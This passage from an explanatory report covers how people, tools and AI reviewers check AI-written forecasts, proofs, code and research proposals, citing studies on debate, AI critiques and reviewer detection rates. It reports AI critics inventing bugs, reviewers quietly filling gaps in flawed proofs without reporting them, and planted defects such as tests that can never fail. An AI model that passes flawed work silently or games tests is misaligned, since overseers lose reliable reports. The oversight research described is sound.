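These numbers fit the advice in Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) for organisers who want to find skilled forecasters and have the resources. They recommend starting with thousands of people, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and choosing the top 2%. With so many people, some will do well by luck. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) questions whether the winner of a large tournament is likely to be one of its most accurate forecasters. The same caution applies when someone tests 50 AI models and picks the one with the best score.

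The calculation also assumes independent questions. If 100 questions all depend on whether a war breaks out, they provide little more evidence than one.

### Can readers tell from the explanation?

Because track records take so long to build, people often judge a forecast by its explanation. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to test how well this works. A US intelligence agency sponsored the tournament from 2011 to 2015, and one question was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014.

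In the last season, participants rated the usefulness of other people's explanations from 1 to 5, following a checklist of good forecasting practice. They had already made forecasts on the same questions, and they saw each explanation but not the probability. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 explanations, which averaged about 11 ratings each. They measured each forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with the Brier score of the median of recent forecasts on the same question.

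They compared the ratings with an AI-based method. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored each explanation for 60 patterns, such as reliance on past statistics or extreme confidence. A formula then combined these scores, using the weights that had best predicted accuracy in earlier seasons. The researchers also applied a version of this formula to a later forecasting study in which people had rated explanations for helpfulness. The table gives correlations with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

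| | Human ratings | AI scores and formula |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts, tournament | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Single forecasts, later study | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Forecasters' averages, tournament | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Forecasters' averages, later study | 0.33 | 0.46 |

A correlation of 0.07 is very weak. If ratings and accuracy followed bell curves, the higher-rated of two explanations would belong to the more accurate forecast only about 52% of the time. But luck limits how well anything can predict the accuracy of a single forecast. In a related comparison from the same tournament, even a forecaster's record from the previous season had a correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of their single forecasts. The ratings were better for identifying bad forecasts than good ones. Within the middle and top thirds of explanations, forecasts with higher-rated explanations were no more accurate.

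The tournament comparison was unfair to the human raters. GPT-4o saw the probability, so it could check whether the explanation supported it, which was one of the most useful patterns. The formula was also trained on the outcomes of 28,542 earlier forecasts, and GPT-4o's training data might have included the outcomes of some of the events. In the later study, the questions resolved after that training data ended, and human ratings did slightly better on single forecasts.

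Raters' scores had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of length, although length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of a forecast. Raters also gave too much credit for citing facts. They hardly penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a bad forecast once the researchers controlled for the other patterns. Raters didn't agree much with each other either, and the average correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.33.

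*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) trained programs to recognise skilled forecasters from their writing. The programs could tell the 500 best forecasters on a public forecasting website from the 500 worst with about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65% with the best and worst 1,000, which included more people of middling skill. Telling the most accurate forecasts of company earnings from the least accurate was also hard, and the programs were right roughly 60 to 70% of the time.

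Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, focused on whether forecasters compared an event with similar past events. Asked whether North Korea would launch a missile, one forecaster speculated about how its leader behaves when he feels ignored, and another noted when the last such launch took place. The researchers used a program to look for explanations of the second kind. Forecasters who wrote more of them tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 among 485 paid online workers and 0.32 in the tournament that the 2026 paper also used. In the tournament's last year, forecasters could also tick a box to say they had made such a comparison. Ticking the box had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, so asking for the base rate is better than asking whether someone used one.

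Hedging is a less dependable sign of accuracy. On the public website, the best forecasters made more uncertain statements than the worst, but in the earnings data, the more accurate forecasts contained fewer. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found that tentative wording was associated with accuracy among the online workers but not in the tournament.

The length of an explanation seems to reflect the forecaster rather than the particular forecast. The best forecasters in Zong and colleagues' study wrote an average of 69 words and punctuation marks per explanation, while the worst wrote 47. Perhaps people who take forecasting seriously also write more. An AI can write 500 words about any forecast in seconds, so the length of its explanation isn't a sign of effort. It can also add a base rate after settling on a number. These studies measured how people write, and the same patterns may not indicate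 accuracy in an AI's writing.

### Judging by a single result

Once an outcome is known, people often judge forecasts in ways that conflict with the Brier score. Suppose one pundit predicts that Smith will beat Jones by 12 points, another predicts that Jones will win by 2, and Smith wins by 4. The second pundit was closer, with an error of 6 points instead of 8, but people tend to prefer the first, who picked the winner. That preference makes sense if only the winner matters, but it is a poor way to find the better forecaster because luck partly decides close races.

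A study described in INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) found that people often prefer predictions with a better chance of being exactly right, even at the risk of larger mistakes. Developers design most forecasting models to keep the average error small, so a user and a developer may disagree about which model is better while looking at the same results.

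The wording of a probability also affects how people judge a forecast. In eight studies by Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince, summarised by the American Marketing Association in *Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015), people considered a forecast of 70% more accurate than one of 30%, and thought the forecaster had done more research. But both numbers can express the same forecast, since a 30% chance that one team will win a basketball game is a 70% chance that the other will. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* reports that people rate a prediction more highly when its wording matches the outcome, even if they have seen both wordings and judged them equivalent.

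In an experiment in *How Helpful is a Coin Toss?* (Naborn and Perfecto, 2022), people chose between seeing a prediction from a model that was right 50% of the time and one from a model that was right 30% of the time. About 78% chose the 50% model, which is no better than a coin toss. If there are only two possible outcomes, predicting the opposite of what the 30% model predicted would be right 70% of the time.

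Ranges create a similar problem. *Boundary effect* proposes that people treat an outcome outside a forecast range as proof that the forecast was wrong, even when some outcomes should fall outside it. If an AI gives ranges that should contain the answer 80% of the time, a user should expect one in five to miss, and ranges that never miss are too wide.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Still, it is safer to let a program calculate the forecasts' scores. A person can also restate a forecast in terms of the opposite event and see whether it still seems as good.

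### Choosing factors and combining them

Research on prediction provides the strongest support for having people judge structure and using tools to check detail. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) argues that people are good at choosing which factors matter and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the outcome, but bad at combining them. He recommends combining them with a linear model, which multiplies each factor by a weight and adds the results.

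A university could, for example, predict how well applicants will do by adding their test scores and grades, each expressed as a distance above or below the average. It doesn't need to find the best weights. Dawes compared several ways of choosing weights with the judgments of clinical psychologists, students and a university admissions committee. The table gives correlations between the predictions and the outcomes.

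| Prediction | People | Formula imitating the people | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

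Formulas that imitated people's own judgments beat the people, probably because a formula applies the same policy every time. Random weights did about as well as these imitations or better, as long as each factor had the right sign. Equal weights did better still. So the exact weights matter little. If X and Y are unrelated and vary equally, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. The sign matters far more, since X + Y and X − Y have a correlation of zero.

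In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features, and then rated the overall severity. These ratings didn't predict how long patients lived, but a formula that used the recorded features did. The doctors evidently noticed relevant features but combined them poorly.

The Denver police divided the work in a similar way when they chose new ammunition in the 1970s. Policymakers decided which effects mattered, ballistics experts rated each bullet on them, and a formula weighted the effects equally. The chosen bullet stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to cause injury. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were worth considering, because each of the others was worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and safety. Any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight, so the case is better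 evidence for dividing the work this way than for weighting the effects equally.

### How far Dawes's evidence goes

This evidence is much stronger on combining factors than on choosing them. In the studies in the table, researchers or the university had already selected the factors the judges used. The studies didn't test whether the judges would have chosen good factors themselves, or whether a program would have chosen better ones. Einhorn's doctors did identify the relevant features, but that study didn't compare them with another way of identifying features.

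The tournament ratings only partly fit Dawes's argument, which implies that people should be good at choosing which factors matter but bad at weighting them. As he would expect, the raters mostly rewarded patterns that went with accuracy and penalised patterns that didn't, but got the weights wrong. However, they also chose a factor badly, because they gave a large weight to length, which was almost irrelevant to accuracy.

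Some of Dawes's numbers are also unreliable. The admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students, so chance could easily move it by 0.2 in either direction. The committee had already rejected the applicants it liked least, which makes its judgment look worse than it was.

Dawes's division also doesn't quite match the one between structure and detail, since he leaves the sign of each factor to people. His judges were making predictions rather than checking someone else's for mistakes, so people who combine factors badly might still notice when an AI has left one out.

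A common objection to formulas is that they ignore rare facts. Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book started this line of research, gave the example of a formula that gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore that forecast. No formula can include every such fact, but a person or an AI that reads widely may notice one.

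People see broken-leg exceptions too often. Dawes warns that when a university admits someone with a low score for a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Memorable exceptions also make people too confident in their intuition. One hospital stopped using a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors, even though it made better predictions than clinicians. A sensible policy is to allow exceptions, require a written reason for each, and later compare the changed predictions with the formula's original ones.

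Dawes also considered the objection that better experts would beat the formulas. In the study of psychiatric diagnosis, only 5 of 29 clinicians did better than a formula with equal weights, and none did better than the best-fitting formula. By 1979 he knew of no study in which clinical judgment beat statistical prediction when both used the same information.

That last condition matters because experts usually have more information than a formula does. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found few studies, and in these the rules for diagnosing patients were rarely better than doctors' judgment. The method that missed fewer cases of disease generally also correctly cleared fewer people. Doctors who examine a patient can notice things that a rule leaves out, which may partly explain why these results are much less favourable to formulas than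 Dawes's.

Dawes gives good reason to let a formula combine the factors people have agreed on, at least when past cases show which factors predict the outcome. He doesn't show that people choose factors better than an AI would, or that they reliably catch structural errors in a finished forecast.

### Long-range forecasts by AI

An AI can make thousands of forecasts in an afternoon, but people can't check them until the events happen. If the forecasts are about 2040, nobody can collect enough outcomes in time to decide whether to trust the model, which will be obsolete by then. Testing it on past events is quicker, but only works if it didn't learn the outcomes in training.

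Developers can measure skill at short-range forecasting much sooner. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports scores of 70.6% for superforecasters and 67.9% for the best AI systems, on an index where higher is better. Newer models may have closed the gap. But a good record on events a few months away is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting events fifteen years away, because there is more time for unforeseen things to happen.

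People can get earlier evidence about a long-range forecast by checking what it implies about the near future. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that the town will need a second school by 2040, because young families will keep moving in. It should also be able to forecast next year's enrolment and how many homes families will buy. If those forecasts prove inaccurate, the argument loses support long before 2040. Accurate forecasts would suggest that families are arriving as expected, though they may not keep coming.

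The town can also ask the question in several ways, such as whether one school will still be enough in 2040. The probabilities for the original question and this opposite version should add up to 100%. If repeated answers range from 40% to 75%, the town shouldn't rely much on the 60%. For a second opinion, local officials could list the factors that affect enrolment and whether each raises or lowers it, then combine them with a simple formula that uses data from similar towns.

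How closely the town needs to check the forecast depends on the decision. If reserving land for a school is cheap enough to be worth doing at any probability above 20%, it doesn't matter whether the right figure is 50% or 70%. The checkers can concentrate on looking for reasons it might be below 20%.

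## Using another AI as the checker

Town officials can question one forecast about a school, but not the thousands that an AI can write in an afternoon. A tool can check that many, but only if they fit its fixed rule. An AI reviewer, a model that someone asks to check another model's work, can read thousands of arguments, proofs or programs that no fixed rule covers.

An AI reviewer's verdicts are less dependable than a tool's. The same reviewer may pass a proof on one reading and reject it on the next, and a change in its instructions can change its verdict. It may also miss the same kinds of errors as the AI that wrote the work. So before relying on an AI reviewer, people need to know its detection rate and false-alarm rate, just as they would for a person.

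### Verdicts, critiques and debates

Suppose the council from the earlier example wants to check the AI's case for an electric bus. That argument was inconsistent about whether the bus would recharge at lunchtime, and it left out the bus's shorter range in winter.

The simplest arrangement is to ask an AI reviewer for a direct verdict. The council gives the reviewer the argument, the question it answers and the bus company's fact sheet, and explains what counts as a fault. The reviewer then passes or flags the argument. This is cheap enough to do for every document, several times if necessary. But no person checks the verdict, so nobody catches the reviewer's mistakes.

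In a critique, the reviewer lists its objections and a person judges them. The reviewer might quote the two sentences about recharging and point out that they conflict. It might also say that heating uses part of the charge in winter. A council officer checks each objection against the argument and the fact sheet, rejects the bad ones and makes a decision. Checking an objection is usually easier than finding it, so having a person judge them should reduce false alarms. It helps less with faults the reviewer missed, because people may not look for them. For example, developers who started from an AI's code review searched mainly in the places it had flagged.

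In a debate, one AI argues that the council should buy the bus, and another argues that it shouldn't. They reply to each other until the dispute comes down to something a human judge can check, such as whether the bus can cover 180 km on a January day. The judge then picks the winner. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones, because the opponent knows enough to show where they fail. Obfuscated arguments could undermine this, because the honest side may know that an argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it.

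### When people judge critiques and debates

The best-known experiments with human judges date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read an AI's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues found that AI critics reviewing code sometimes invented bugs. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer invented ones.

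Early results on debate were mixed. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that reading a single round of arguments didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters reply to each other. The debaters had read a story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases.

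Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters for a similar task in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor a debate. The 10-point increase in the 2023 experiment is a fairer measure of what debate adds, because the comparison group also had an expert's help. In both experiments, the debaters could settle some disputes by quoting the story, which they couldn't do in a dispute about whether a town will need a second school.

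*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research of this kind has focused on whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less on whether they find the real flaw. This matters because a judge who rejects a bad argument for the wrong reason may well accept the next bad argument.

Palod and colleagues' study used texts for and against each exam answer, much like a debate in which a single AI writes both sides. The groups were too small to show whether the texts helped. Research on direct AI verdicts has grown to hundreds of studies.

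### How well AI reviewers check proofs

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models check AI-written olympiad proofs that human experts had already graded. For most of the proofs, the researchers counted anything short of full marks as flawed. The models were not given a solution or marking scheme.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound proofs that the reviewer passes. A reviewer that flags every proof or passes every proof scores 50%. The models' averages ranged from 76.6% for a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B, to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

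Instructions greatly affected the models' verdicts. When a prompt told them to check strictly, step by step, most missed almost no flawed proofs but rejected many sound ones, and the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model working step by step may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem. The models also gave different verdicts when they checked the same proof again. Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict three times in a row on only 76.8% of one set of proofs.

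When the smaller models passed a flawed proof, they often either repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or supplied a missing justification themselves and didn't report the gap. Human readers may also fill in a missing premise without noticing. Naik and colleagues make use of this gap-filling in one of their prompts, where they ask the model to repair the proof and to reject the original if it needed repairs.

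The most sceptical prompt correctly identified 108 of 140 errors, while 12 different prompts together identified 137. But rejecting every proof that fails under any one prompt would produce many false alarms, because individual prompts rejected up to 37% of sound proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore combined 12 verdicts from eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight of the verdicts were favourable. With this method, an open model called GPT-OSS-120B caught 86% of the flawed proofs in one dataset and rejected 14% of the sound ones.

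If half of the proofs are flawed, a proof that passes this check still has a 14% chance of being wrong. If a fifth are flawed, the chance is about 4%. GPT-5.2 reportedly caught 95% of the flawed proofs in the same dataset with a single prompt, but had a higher false-alarm rate. The paper describes a miss rate of 14% as "well below" GPT-5.2's 5%, so one of these figures may be wrong.

### The price of a strict reviewer

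The trade-off between missed faults and false alarms is clearest in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026). The pipeline is a group of AI agents that analyse X-ray data and write new programs when they need them. Each program must pass automatic checks, such as tests and a search for suspicious phrases. Then an AI reviewer from a different company than the model that wrote the program reads the code.

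Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the code, including invented data, a flipped sign, a confusion of degrees with radians, and tests that could never fail. The automatic checks stopped 18 of them. Eight AI models then reviewed the other 47, along with 69 changes that had no planted defect. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes.

The strictest model, GPT-5.6-sol, caught 46 defects and rejected 40 sound changes. The table shows how it would do on 1,000 changes if 200 were faulty. The other column shows a hypothetical lenient reviewer with the lowest detection rate and the lowest false-alarm rate in the experiment, though those two rates may come from different models.

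| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes flagged | 196 | 132 |
| Faulty changes passed | 4 | 68 |
| Sound changes flagged | 464 | 0 |
| Sound changes passed | 336 | 800 |
| Chance that a passed change is faulty | 1.2% | 7.8% |

The strict reviewer catches 64 more faulty changes and raises 464 more false alarms, about seven for each extra fault it catches. It is the better choice if missing a fault is more than about seven times as bad as dealing with a false alarm. Zhou chose the strict reviewer because a faulty program in a scientific toolkit could spoil every later result that uses it.

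That choice sometimes left the pipeline with no program. A program can be submitted only five times, and in 3 of 10 trials with one of the coding models, the reviewer still had an objection after the fifth. About 70% of the strict reviewer's flags in the table are false alarms, so if people had to sort through the flags, they might start to ignore them.

The false-alarm rate of 40 in 69 is probably an overestimate, though. Changes counted as sound if they had no planted defect, but most of the objections to them pointed to real weaknesses, usually incomplete tests. The detection rate may also be an overestimate. Eleven of the 47 defects came from objections that the pipeline's own reviewer had raised during earlier work, so an AI reviewer was already known to notice those faults.

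The verdicts also varied. GPT-5.6-sol missed one defect, in a test that checked nothing, but caught it when Zhou ran the benchmark again. The GPT models sometimes passed and sometimes rejected the same correct change.

In this experiment, the AI reviewer was good at finding both structural and numerical faults. It caught all 15 defects that gave wrong results without failing a test, including the flipped sign. If AI reviewers do as well elsewhere, the division "tools for detail, people for structure" is incomplete, because AI reviewers can check some of both.

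### Naming the flaw

A reviewer can correctly judge that an answer is flawed without identifying the flaw. This matters when a person has to judge the reviewer's critique or an author has to correct the flaw. Recchia and colleagues tested how well reviewers could detect and identify flaws in long answers in medicine, science, law, coding and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had marked each answer as correct or flawed and, for most of the material, had described the flaw. Another AI decided whether the reviewer's description matched the expert's.

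The table compares the best model's success at naming flaws with that of experts who hadn't written the original descriptions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do much better.

| Material | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether code works | 77% | 60% |
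| Arguments that are right about the code for the wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

The last row covers arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but misidentified what was wrong with it. Models and people both did worst on these. When a conclusion is wrong, a reviewer can infer that the argument contains a fault, but here the verdicts were right, so reviewers had no such clue. The figures for experts are low partly because two people may describe the same fault differently. In the first row, the expert was a single clinician, while several clinicians had produced the answer key.

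GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at telling correct science answers from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaws. Since a model that judges answers well may still critique them poorly, a team that wants critiques should test the reviewer on writing them.

For verdicts, Recchia and colleagues report F1, a score that combines missed flaws and false alarms into one number and can hide the trade-off between them. The best model's F1 was 0.80 on the science answers, half of which were flawed. A reviewer would get this score if it caught two thirds of the flaws and raised no false alarms, or if it caught every flaw but rejected half of the sound answers. Someone choosing a reviewer would need to know how many flaws it misses and how many sound answers it rejects.

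Looking only at a reviewer's flags can also mislead people about how often it flags sound work. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, an AI judge checked 1,395 proofs that another AI had written for theorems by Euclid, and flagged 29. Two human experts confirmed 26 of the errors and overruled the judge on three, so about 10% of its flags were wrong. But the judge also passed well over a thousand proofs. If nearly all of those were sound, it wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of the sound proofs.

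We can learn very little about the judge's detection rate from the experts' review. The experts examined only 18 of the 1,366 proofs the judge had passed, all from a group in which the AI had taken a different route from the human proof. They found no errors, but even if 15% of that group had been flawed, there was about a 5% chance that a sample of 18 would include no flawed proofs. The judge was also instructed to presume that a proof was valid, which helps explain why it raised so few false alarms and may have made it miss errors. The experts read the judge's explanation before deciding whether each error was real, which could have made them more likely to agree with it.

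### Stronger authors and shared blind spots

The share of errors an AI reviewer catches also depends on which model wrote the work. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then checked each other's solutions. Errors by stronger models were harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the weak model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

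Suppose the weak model is wrong 40% of the time, the strong one is wrong 15% of the time, and the reviewer rejects 5% of sound solutions from either. A solution from the weak model that passes the check has about an 18% chance of being wrong, down from 40%. For the strong model, the chance falls only from 15% to 13%, though the strong model is still the better choice.

The researchers explain that weak models make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models tend to make one mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. People reading AI explanations also found contradictions easier to catch than omissions. Better models may therefore make the kind of error that both people and AI reviewers tend to miss. The models in this study are old, but the pattern also appeared with a larger model and with models that reason at length, and there is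 no obvious reason for it to have disappeared since.

Harder problems led to more false alarms, in which the checker rejects a correct solution. Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they may raise a false alarm when their own answer is wrong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems. When the AI that wrote the solution was stronger, checkers missed more errors.

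Another possible explanation for the most striking comparison, 68% against 17%, is that Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same company and may have learned some of the same mistakes. This can't explain the whole pattern, because nearly all the reviewers did worse on stronger authors, including those from other companies. But it is a reason to choose a reviewer from a different developer than the author's. Zhou, Xu and colleagues mention a study by Lu and colleagues that found such pairings particularly effective.

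The astrophysics pipeline follows this advice, although Zhou presents shared blind spots as a conjecture. In five trials, though, the reviewer and the coding model came from the same company. The reviewer rejected that model's work an average of 2.8 times per trial, at least as often as any other model's. So it doesn't seem to have been lenient, but we can't tell from the number of rejections whether both models missed the same faults.

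Models from different companies may still share blind spots. Naik and colleagues developed their prompts with one small model, found that the same prompts also helped models from another company, and concluded that many of the weaknesses are general. Asking the same model the same thing again doesn't solve the problem either. When they ran the best single prompt 12 times and counted votes, the results were worse than with a mixture of prompts, because a model that overlooks something once will often overlook it again.

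One way to measure shared blind spots is to plant faults, record which ones each reviewer misses, and count how many both miss. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the faults and their misses are unrelated, about 4% of the faults should get past both. If 15% get past both, the second reviewer is adding much less than you would expect from its 20% miss rate.

### Flaws that people had missed

People and AIs can miss different errors, so an AI reviewer is useful even where experts have already looked. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical security flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). PHP's code is public and programmers have worked on it for decades, but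 released versions still contained both flaws.

The flaws were real, and within days attackers had used them to break into servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). An AI reviewer can be especially useful for security because people can often test a reported flaw by trying an attack on a spare machine. Dismissing a false alarm this way takes less work than having an expert reread a long argument.

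The case provides neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, because nobody knows how many other flaws the audits missed, and the news reports count only the flaws that turned out to be real. People ran the audits, so the credit belongs to the researchers and models together.

### When experts disagree

Research proposals can't be checked by running a test, so a checker has to judge their quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of AI-written proposals, and a model has to choose the one in each pair that an expert preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the expert 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

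Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, each score could easily be off by 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. But the results show no sign that progress in mathematics and coding has carried over to this kind of judgment.

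Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Changing the order of two proposals could move a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points. An AI had written each proposal in response to a question, and the models gave too much weight to how well the proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

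The labels came from ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Each label in the benchmark is one researcher's preference between two proposals. That researcher felt strongly confident and gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart.

Before the discussions, another researcher agreed with a preference only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion. For the final benchmark, agreement was an estimated 77%, based on comparing scores from researchers who may each have read only one of the two proposals. When Baig and colleagues used only researchers who had read both, agreement was 83%, but this covered only 50 of the pairs.

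A simple calculation gives an idea of what such a label is worth. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance that they agree is

a² + (1 − a)²

If they agree 77% of the time, a is about 87%, so even a perfect judge would match the labels only about 87% of the time. A model that matches 60% of the labels would choose the better proposal about 64% of the time. If they agree only 53% of the time, a is about 62%, and the labels would be of little use for testing or training a model.

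These figures assume that researchers make unrelated mistakes. If they share a mistaken belief about which methods work, they will agree and all be wrong. The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer, and whether there is one depends on what they disagree about. Baig and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in recordings of the discussions. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes, so labels collected afterwards should be better.

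Another 23% of the disagreements were about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Research could eventually settle those. But 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success. In those cases the label records one researcher's priorities, not a fact, and a model that gives a different answer may only be weighting the criteria differently.

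The researchers also spent only about six minutes reading each proposal and four discussing it. A reader who commented on the *TASTE* announcement suggested that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. People who had a day for each proposal might agree more often, or might find better reasons to disagree.

A stronger test would be to carry out some of the proposals and see whether people or models had predicted the results better. These proposals were modeled on human-written ones that each called for one or two researchers and about four months of work, so the test would take a lot of labor. The test would settle many of the factual disagreements, but people would still have to decide which results were worth having.

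## Deciding who checks each claim

People, tools and AI reviewers miss different errors, so anyone who has to approve an AI's work needs a way to divide the checking among them. They should base it on measured detection rates where those exist, and a team without them can measure its own.

### Sorting the claims

The AI estimated that the town's footbridge would cost $6 million, counting steel, foundations, labour and a 20% reserve. The checker first lists the estimate's claims. Two of the most important are unstated: that the estimate is for the bridge the town asked about, and that it leaves out no large cost. It makes sense to check the bridge first, because even a correct total is useless if it is for the wrong bridge.

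The next step is to ask whether a fixed rule can settle each claim. A calculator can confirm the sums. But every rule relies on assumptions, which are further claims for a person to check. Here the assumptions are the tonnage and price of the steel, which an engineer and a supplier can confirm. Similarly, a proof assistant's result depends on the formal statement meaning what its author intended.

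Some claims can't be checked with a rule and would take people too long to check. Suppose the estimate comes with 80 pages on ground conditions. An AI reviewer can compare those pages with the soil survey and list any contradictions for the engineer to judge.

The remaining claims go on a list of things nobody has checked, with a note of what would settle each one. For example, nobody can know whether the 20% reserve is enough until the town has built the bridge. Other claims are on the list only because checking them would take too long. The forum post *scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative* argues that lack of time is the more common obstacle. People could eventually judge almost any single action by an AI, but they can't spend that long on each of thousands. The list should show why each claim is unchecked, because a bigger budget helps only with claims that somebody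 could check.

The table applies this procedure to other kinds of claim. The second checker looks for what the first tends to miss.

| Claim | First checker | Second checker | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer addresses the question | The person who asked | AI reviewer that sees only the question and the answer | A good answer to a similar question passes |
| Nothing important is missing | Person who lists what is needed before reading | AI reviewer that searches for each item on the list | Readers fill the gap without noticing |
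| The claims don't contradict each other | AI reviewer | Person who judges its objections | The person never looks for what the reviewer missed |
| A calculation is right | Calculator or program | Person who compares the inputs with their source | Right sum, wrong inputs |
| A source supports a statement | Person who opens the source | AI reviewer that quotes the relevant passage | The source exists but doesn't support the statement |
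| A formal proof is valid | Proof assistant | Expert who reads the statement and definitions | The proof establishes a different theorem |
| An informal proof is valid | AI reviewer with several prompts | Expert who starts with the hardest step | A missing step passes as "standard" |
| Code does what people want | Tests based on the specification | Programmer who reads the code | The specification leaves out a case |
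| A chart or average is accurate | Program that recalculates it from the data | Person who asks whether it measures the right thing | An accurate figure for the wrong quantity |
| Several factors add up to a forecast | Formula | Person who looks for rare exceptions | People see too many exceptions |
| One goal matters more than another | The person responsible for the decision | None | A preference passes for a fact |

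Code needs a human reader as well as tests, because maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed their tests. Forecasts need a formula to combine the factors because, as Dawes showed, people are better at choosing factors than at combining them.

Omissions are the hardest errors to assign to a checker. Ordinary readers found only 39% of the omissions Park and colleagues planted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and did about as badly on factual errors. In the paper's own tests, AI judges were poor at noticing what clinical notes left out, and none of five kinds of remedy fixed this. So in the table, a person first lists what is needed, and an AI reviewer only searches for each item.

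### What a check costs

The best checker for a claim is the one with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of its mistakes. For one claim, the expected cost is

c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fR

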